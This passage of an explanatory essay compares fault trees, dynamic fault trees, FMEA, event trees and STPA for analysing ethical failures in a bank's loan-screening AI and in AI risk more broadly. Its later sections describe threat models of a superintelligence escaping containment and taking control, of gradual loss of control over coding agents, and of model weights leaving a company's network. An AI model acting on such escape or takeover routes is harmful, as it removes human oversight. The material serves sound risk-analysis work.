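Pandora describes longer sequences as pairs, such as "A before C" and "B before C", which makes probabilities difficult to calculate. Suppose A, B and C all occur and every order is equally likely. Each pair then has a probability of one half, and multiplying the two probabilities gives one quarter. But C comes last in two of the six possible orders, so the probability that both pairs hold is actually one third. The pairs are not independent, because both involve C.

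Schilling's own method, temporal fault tree analysis, borrows from Pandora but rewrites the tree as sequences that can't happen together. In the example these are "A, B, C" and "B, A, C", each with a probability of one sixth, which add up to one third. The analyst gets both the sequences and their probabilities without a state space. The expressions can still become very long, since ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders. Schilling offers a shorter notation and two approximations to reduce the work, and demonstrates the method on a car's electronic control unit.

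### When two programs give different answers

The meaning of "before" is unclear when two events happen at once. Independent events practically never do, but a shared cause can easily make two events simultaneous. Suppose the handover software runs on the same server as the loan model, and the model goes offline only when the server crashes. Each crash stops both at once, so the analyst has to decide whether the priority-AND gate should fire.

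*One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) compares published definitions of the gates and finds that they differ on whether a priority-AND gate fires when its inputs occur together. An inclusive gate does, while a strict one requires the left input to come first. Of the analysis programs the paper compares, Galileo and Storm use the inclusive version and DFTCalc uses the strict one.

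Katoen (2023) shows how much this can matter in a tree with the same structure as the server example and rates of 0.1 and 0.5. For one unit of time, DFTCalc gives a failure probability of 0.0175, which is the chance that the handover software fails by itself before the server crashes. Storm gives 0.3935, which is the chance of any server crash. Katoen attributes the difference to the way failures spread through the tree. If the crash reaches the gate through "model goes offline" before it reaches "handover software fails", a program can treat the events as having happened in the harmless order.

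The higher figure is right for the bank because every crash leaves applications with nowhere to go. The strict definition would make the risk look 22 times smaller. For consent, though, the strict definition is right. If a single click both submits an applicant's records and gives permission to use them, the bank has done nothing wrong, but an inclusive gate would count the click as a failure.

Definitions of the spare gate differ as well. If one crash stops the loan model and the fraud model together, both need the same underwriter. Under some definitions, the choice between them is random. Others leave it open, which can produce a range of probabilities instead of one. The bank should decide which model gets the underwriter first and put that rule into the fault tree, rather than leave it to the software, because the choice determines which customers have to wait.

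Pekaric and colleagues, whose tools convert attack-fault trees into dynamic fault trees, also warn that these trees exist in "different dialects". An analyst can tell which dialect a program uses by entering the small server tree and checking whether the result is 0.0175 or 0.3935. The analyst's report should name the program and define each gate, because readers could otherwise draw two very different conclusions from the same diagram.

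### What is still missing

Dynamic fault trees, like standard ones, can't contain feedback loops. Junges, Katoen and colleagues assume that the links between events never form a loop, and note that all the known literature does the same. The restriction comes from the tree, since a Markov chain can return to an earlier state. The retraining example, in which the chance of bias is 0.1 after a clean cycle and 0.5 after a biased one, is already a two-state Markov chain. In the long run, one cycle in six would be biased. But the analyst has to build that chain directly, because no dynamic gate represents the loop.

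The usual methods also need a failure rate for every basic event, and most assume that the rate is constant. A constant rate would make drift as likely in the week after retraining as two years later. Petri nets remove the need for constant rates, but somebody still has to know how the rate changes. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) provides a way to calculate with uncertain probabilities in standard trees and leaves dynamic trees to future work.

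For ethical events, uncertainty about the rates will often matter more than order. If the bank's guess for one of two rare events could be wrong by a factor of five, correcting for order adds little accuracy, since it only roughly halves their combined probability. Finding the sequences can still be useful, because they don't depend on the rates.

Trees with dynamic gates still use yes-or-no events, as standard trees do. The analyst can divide a worsening gap into stages at three, five and ten points, but each extra stage is another event, which increases the number of possible histories.

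A limited search found no published dynamic fault tree with a machine-learned component or an ethical event. The closest work is on automated driving. *Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems*, a collaboration between BMW and RWTH Aachen University by Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, builds dynamic trees with up to 300 elements to compare safety concepts and electronic architectures. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) explains that such vehicles have to keep operating after a failure, and that standard trees can't accurately represent the spares and dependencies this requires. This work is good evidence that dynamic trees can represent backup arrangements in a complicated machine, including one that runs AI, but it doesn't show that they can represent a reviewer who gradually stops reading the files or a bank that asks for permission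 too late.

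## Deciding whether a fault tree is the right method

A reviewer who gradually stops reading files fits badly into any fault tree, with or without gates for order. If most of a system's ethical trouble is likely to come from slow changes like that, the analyst should probably use another method. Five questions help to settle this before anyone draws a gate:

1. Is the failure known? Somebody has to be able to word the top event. The bank can do this for wrongful rejections, but not for "whatever our new chatbot might do to customers".
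2. Can people list the causes? The list needn't be perfect, but a tree with half its causes missing makes a system look much safer than it is.
3. Do several things have to go wrong together? If any single fault causes the harm, the whole tree is one OR gate, and a plain list would do as well.
4. Does order or feedback matter? A dynamic fault tree can represent order, but no fault tree can contain a loop.
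5. Who has to read the result? A bank's board can read six cut sets in a minute, but few of its members could check a Markov chain.

A fault tree suits the loan-screening system fairly well. The bank can define the failure and list most of its causes, and both safeguards have to fail before the rejections stand. The order of events matters only for drift. The tree's main gap is the loop that forms when the bank retrains its model on its own past decisions. Three other methods would each give the bank something that the tree doesn't.

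### FMEA, which starts from the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, the analyst goes through the system part by part and records how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compare it with fault trees and several other methods. They also describe the extended version, FMECA, in which the analyst rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection and combines the ratings into a priority number. With invented ratings from 1 to 10, multiplied together, part of the bank's table might look like this:

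| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records: no age labels | Monitor and reviewer can't find the affected applicants | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Reviewer: approves rejections unread | Rejections go uncorrected, but the monitor still alerts staff | 3 | 7 | 8 | 168 |
| Monitor: out of service | Staff get no alert, but the reviewer still corrects rejections | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

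The table gives the missing labels and the careless reviewer the same priority. But by the loan tree's probabilities, eliminating the missing labels reduces the risk by 87 percent, while a perfectly careful reviewer reduces it by only 12 percent. The table also has no row for the monitor and the reviewer failing together. Each gets a low severity rating because the other is supposed to be working.

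FMEA is better for a team that doesn't yet know which failures to worry about. An analyst who starts with customer records and asks what could go wrong with them may discover a privacy leak, a wrong date of birth or a missing label. The method needs only a list of parts, and anyone can read the resulting table. But analysts can easily overlook unfairness in a part that works as its designers intended. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA as a technique for improving reliability, and a lending model can be reliable while unfairly rejecting the same pensioners every time.

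### Event trees, which follow a fault forwards

An event tree starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. For the bank, using the probabilities from the fault tree:

```
Model wrongly rejects too many older applicants
├─ No age labels (0.10): rejections stand                      0.1000
└─ Age labels present (0.90)
   ├─ Monitor running (0.95): bank repairs the model           0.8550
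   └─ Monitor out of service (0.05)
      ├─ Reviewer reads the files (0.70): reviewer reverses    0.0315
      │  the rejections
      └─ Reviewer doesn't (0.30): rejections stand             0.0135
```

The probabilities of the two paths on which the rejections stand add up to 0.1135. Multiplying this by 0.316, the chance that the model goes wrong, gives 0.0359, the same result as the fault tree.

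The event tree also separates outcomes that the fault tree combines as "no top event". If the monitor works, the bank repairs the model for everyone, but if only the reviewer works, the model is still biased the following month. The analyst can also continue past the top event and ask whether another lender approves the applicant in time, which may decide whether the applicant loses a house or only a few hours.

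Each tree covers only one initial fault, and ten yes-or-no branches can produce 1,024 paths. The analyst must also identify when the fault starts, which is simple when a monitor breaks but hard when a reviewer's attention fades over two years.

Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, as the Reactor Safety Study did. Touzet and colleagues also describe the bow-tie diagram, which puts both in one picture, with the causes of a critical event on the left, its consequences on the right and the safeguards drawn as barriers between them. The diagram works well in a meeting, but it would show the bank's monitor and reviewer as two separate barriers. Unless the analyst marked the missing age labels on both, the drawing would hide the bank's main weakness.

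### STPA, which looks at control

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, comes from work by Nancy Leveson, who proposed in the early 2000s that engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and rules. She and John Thomas later turned this idea into a method for finding hazards. The analyst looks for decisions and commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, even if every part is working. For the bank, the four steps might go like this:

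1. The analyst names the losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The loss is that qualified older people go without loans. The hazard is that the model keeps deciding applications while the gap is above five points.
2. The analyst draws who controls what, and what information comes back. The head of lending can suspend the model, the data team can retrain it, and the monitor and the reviewer report on its decisions.
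3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it or take it at the wrong time. The head of lending might leave the model running after an alert. The data team might retrain it before anyone has corrected last year's wrongful rejections.
4. The analyst works out why a sensible person would do that. Perhaps the alerts go to a manager who has left, or the reviewer's corrections are in a database that the data team never sees.

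The fault tree assumed that staff who receive an alert will fix the problem within 30 days. STPA examines that assumption. It can also represent the retraining loop, because its diagram shows feedback as an arrow. It produces a list of requirements, such as giving the data team the reviewer's corrections before every retraining.

That list contains no cut sets or probabilities, so the bank couldn't use it to work out, for instance, whether a second monitor was worth buying. The work also takes longer, at least for beginners. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 inexperienced students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system. STPA took them longer than the other two methods but produced a wider range of software safety requirements. The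 experiment didn't measure accidents prevented, and none of the three systems involved a question of fairness.

### Three AI systems under STPA

The best evidence on STPA for ethical failures comes from Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, who applied it to three systems:

| System | Type of model | Examples of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of late-onset sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression, with a clinician making the final decision | Death or injury, patient privacy, the physician's credibility |
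| Automatic insulin doses for people with diabetes, in Canada | Reinforcement learning, with no human decision | Death or injury, comfort and autonomy, money |
| Pictures for planning videos | Text-to-image model | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

The three analyses drew on different amounts of information. For the sepsis system, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with a developer. The insulin analysis used monthly meetings with two researchers, and the analysis of the image models used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The team drew three control diagrams for each system, covering different parts of its development and use.

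Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA carried over to AI with few changes. The largest change was in defining the losses. People broadly agree that a plane crash is a loss, but they disagree about harms from AI, so the researchers recommend starting from regulations, published lists of such harms, and consultation with the people affected.

The unsafe actions they found fell into three groups. Some were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump failing to release a dose. Others were poor design decisions or misuse, such as setting an image filter's threshold badly. The rest came from poor communication, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before launch. A common cause was that model developers used another team's data and had no way to report problems to that team.

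The control diagrams also showed that a tool can control its user. Physicians are in charge of the sepsis alarm if the hospital makes it optional, but the alarm constrains their decisions if the hospital requires them to respond. The bank should check whether its model constrains reviewers in the same way, because a reviewer who has to justify every disagreement with the model in writing, but not agreement, is a weaker safeguard than appears in the fault tree.

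Rismani and colleagues turned their work into a guideline called PHASE, which they say lets analysts study the system as a whole, include social harms, trace each harm to someone able to prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards as the system changes. The cases support the first three claims reasonably well. The fourth is weaker because it relies on what a diagram could record rather than on following a system through several versions. The study also had no comparison group using fault trees or FMEA, so it shows that STPA is usable for AI but not that it finds more ethical failures than those methods.

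The researchers acknowledge that the analysis takes expertise and time and depends on the analysts' values. They also say that a diagram of control and feedback represents cooperation and social influence poorly. For example, a reviewer at the bank may approve rejections because everyone else in the office does, even though nobody controls the reviewer in the sense the diagram uses.

### Manion's critique of the assumptions

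Manion (2007) raises a more basic objection in *The epistemology of fault tree analysis*, concluding after a step-by-step review that the method rests on "numerous unproven, even false assumptions". Manion considers this an ethical problem as well as a technical one, because people rely on systems declared safe on the basis of such analyses, and risk professionals have obligations to everyone who bears the risk.

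A fair way to judge this criticism is to look at what an analyst must assume to use the gates and formulas.

Nobody can prove that an analyst has found all the causes of a failure, and for ethical failures the analyst usually hasn't. But a correct cut set is still a real route to failure, however many others are missing, so an incomplete tree can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe.

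*An additional fault never makes things better.* This is false for fairness, because two biases can cancel out. If the model marks older applicants down and the reviewer quietly favours them, the gap between age groups can be zero. A bank shouldn't rely on one fault to hide another, especially since the people who gain may not be the people who lost. But if the bank trains its reviewer to stop favouring older applicants, the model's bias will suddenly show up in the figures, and the fault tree gives no warning of this.

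A fault tree also wrongly assumes that every event either happens or doesn't, when harm comes in degrees. But many decisions are yes-or-no. The bank either suspends the model or keeps using it, and it needs a limit to decide when to suspend it.

*The basic events are independent.* Analysts who multiply probabilities have to assume this or correct for it. Finding the cut sets does not require the assumption, but the common advice to worry less about longer cut sets relies on the events being at least roughly independent.

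*A gate's output always occurs when its input conditions are met.* In the loan tree, thin training data, a failed monitor and a careless reviewer together always cause the top event. In reality, the top event might not occur that year, depending on who applies for loans. An analyst can defend the assumption as deliberate caution, or use a Bayesian network, which allows uncertain links.

A fault tree assumes that the system stays the same. An analyst can redraw the tree for each new version, but this only works for a model that changes every quarter, not for one that changes every hour.

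Manion is therefore largely right about the assumptions, but how much they matter depends on what people use the tree for. A bank needs very few of the assumptions to discover from its tree that missing age labels disable both safeguards, but it needs all of them if it shows the same tree to a regulator as proof that discrimination is almost impossible.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

These assumptions are hardest to defend when the top event is a global catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Such an event has never happened, so there are no records of its causes, and the AI may be far more capable than the people analysing it.

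Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, tried anyway. They considered a scenario in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and successive versions become far more intelligent than humans in every respect. The resulting superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world and causes a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum put six conditions under AND gates, so all of them must hold:

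- It is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Someone creates the seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Reliably preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe, at least in this scenario. Barrett and Baum also linked possible interventions to the events they might affect. For example, review boards for risky research could influence whether someone creates a seed AI and whether its developers use containment.

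Some features of the model are worth copying. Barrett and Baum added "other" events wherever they doubted their list was complete, such as a branch for kinds of seed AI that nobody had proposed. They also marked where they did not know the logic, labeling two gates in the part about safe goals "AND/OR?" because it was unclear whether one successful safety measure would be enough or all of them had to work.

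The probability of failure depends heavily on those two gates. One joins the failures of four measures that developers could take before the AI starts improving itself. The other joins the result to the failure of measures taken during the improvement. If the five failures are independent and each has an invented probability of one half, attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail with a probability of 3 percent when both gates are AND gates and 97 percent when both are OR gates. Better estimates for the five failures would be of little use until somebody determined which type each gate should be.

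Even careful authors can confuse an OR gate with an AND gate. Barrett and Baum explain that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they explain it as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. The second explanation fits their definition, because either kind of measure alone could keep the AI from gaining control.

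They assigned no probabilities because the values were too uncertain, and presented the model as a first version for others to revise. They defended using an established method on the grounds that this risk, like others, involves combinations of events and interactions between people and technology. However, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, warns that fault trees may be too simplistic for catastrophic AI risks, which involve complex interactions between events that aren't simply yes or no. It suggests that STPA or causal mapping may be more suitable.

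### Fault trees inside newer risk models

More recent work uses fault trees as one tool among several. Touzet and colleagues, for example, sketch a tree whose top event is that an AI-enabled disinformation campaign "successfully destabilizes a democratic election". The possible branches are convincing fake media AND human overseers who fail to detect it OR precise targeting of voters OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. The sketch has no brackets, so by the usual rules of logic, amplification alone would destabilise an election. A more plausible version would require fake media and failed detection, plus either targeting or amplification. The top event also needs more work, because people would disagree about whether an election had been destabilised.

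In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to estimate quantities, such as the expected yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, that decision-makers can compare with a limit. They choose representative scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then select indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how much AI at a given score would add to the risk, and combine the answers by simulation. Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

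Fault trees have a small place in this methodology, as one way to lay out the steps from a hazard to harm. They could help estimate an attack's chance of success, because an attack in which every step must work can be modelled as an AND gate. If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds half the time, about 3 percent of attempts succeed. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 70 percent, about 17 percent of attempts succeed, more than five times as many. But a fault tree does not normally include the number of attackers or the amount of damage, and AI may increase both. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their methodology works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

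Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more critical of traditional trees. Engineers can analyse a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but they can't divide a neural network into parts in the same way. An advanced AI system might also find new routes to failure that are missing from the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself". They also distinguish harm caused by incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from harm caused by competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Analysts looking for faults can easily miss the second kind.

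Their framework still uses fault trees. Assessors work forwards from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to possible harms, sometimes with event trees. They also work backwards from a harm to what would make it possible, and the framework recommends fault trees for this. For example, mass manipulation of a society would require advanced psychological modelling, which in turn would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, rather than exact probabilities. They accept less detail on each route to harm to cover more routes.

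### Failures that nobody can list in advance

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a 2026 workshop, argues that nobody can specify all the failure modes of a frontier AI system in advance. The 22 experts at the workshop suggested that many current risk models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help people compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

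The report lists fault trees as one possible structure, alongside event trees, Bayesian networks and others, and finds no consensus on which is best for which risk. According to the report, the field will probably need several models at once. If models with different assumptions disagree about the amount of damage but agree on which safeguard helps most, a decision-maker can still use them to choose a safeguard.

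In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how a company could gradually lose control of AI agents that write its code. They rejected fault trees mainly because fault trees trace accidents to failures of individual parts, which misses dangerous interactions, and because they require a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected event trees and bow-tie diagrams for the same reasons, and FMEA because it catalogues the failures of separate components. Instead, they used STPA and two related methods, one for finding gaps in published safety policies and one for studying how small variations in everyday work can add up to danger.

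The point about triggering events is persuasive, but the point about interactions is only partly right. A fault tree gives little help in finding an interaction, though it can record one that somebody has already found. The loan tree, for example, clearly shows how missing age labels endanger the bank through their effect on two working safeguards.

The workshop's objection is strongest against using a fault tree to estimate the total risk from a frontier system, and weaker against a tree for one specific failure. An AI developer can define the event "a model's weights leave the company's network without permission" without knowing why a model or a thief would try to take them. The developer can then check whether the monitoring system and the limits on outgoing data share a weakness, such as one administrator account that can switch off both. The developer should fix any such weakness, whatever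 else might go wrong. The tree would still need a branch for "any other route". Nobody can estimate the probability of that branch for a system that may invent its own routes, so the developer shouldn't put a probability on the top event.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| One known failure, which happens only if several safeguards fail | Fault tree |
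| The same, but the order of events decides whether there is harm | Dynamic fault tree, or a standard tree with the order written into the events |
| A new system whose important failures are still unknown | FMEA for its parts, and guide words for what users expect |
| One known fault with several possible outcomes | Event tree |
| Decisions shared among people, software and rules, with feedback | STPA |
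| Causes that strongly affect one another, with data to estimate how much | Bayesian network |
| Gradual or open-ended risk from advanced AI | STPA and several scenario models, with fault trees for specific safeguards |

### Checking a finished tree

CSIRO's catalogue entry, which recommends fault trees for ethical failures, offers no test for whether a finished tree is any good. Software doesn't remove the need for one. Jahanian warns that fault tree tools can hide how they reach a result, so its soundness often depends on how well the user understands the method. Someone who didn't draw the tree should go through these questions with the person who did:

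1. Could two people with the same records disagree about whether the top event had occurred?
2. Who chose the group, the measure and the limit, and have the people affected had a chance to object?
3. Which version of the system does the tree cover, and what did the analyst leave out?
4. Is each input to an OR gate enough by itself, and could several smaller causes add up to the same failure?
5. Does each AND gate really need all its inputs, and could one event, person or data source cause more than one of them?
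6. Is there an "any other cause" event wherever the list might be incomplete?
7. Does the same event have the same name everywhere?
8. Does each minimal cut set make sense when someone reads it aloud as a story, and is the harm real in every order?
9. Where did the analyst cut a feedback loop, and who is watching that loop now?
10. Could fixing one fault expose another that it had been cancelling out?
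11. If there are probabilities, where did each come from, would a plausible change in any of them alter the decision, and has anyone recalculated one branch by hand?
12. What will the organisation do differently because of the tree, and who has to check it again after the next change to the system?
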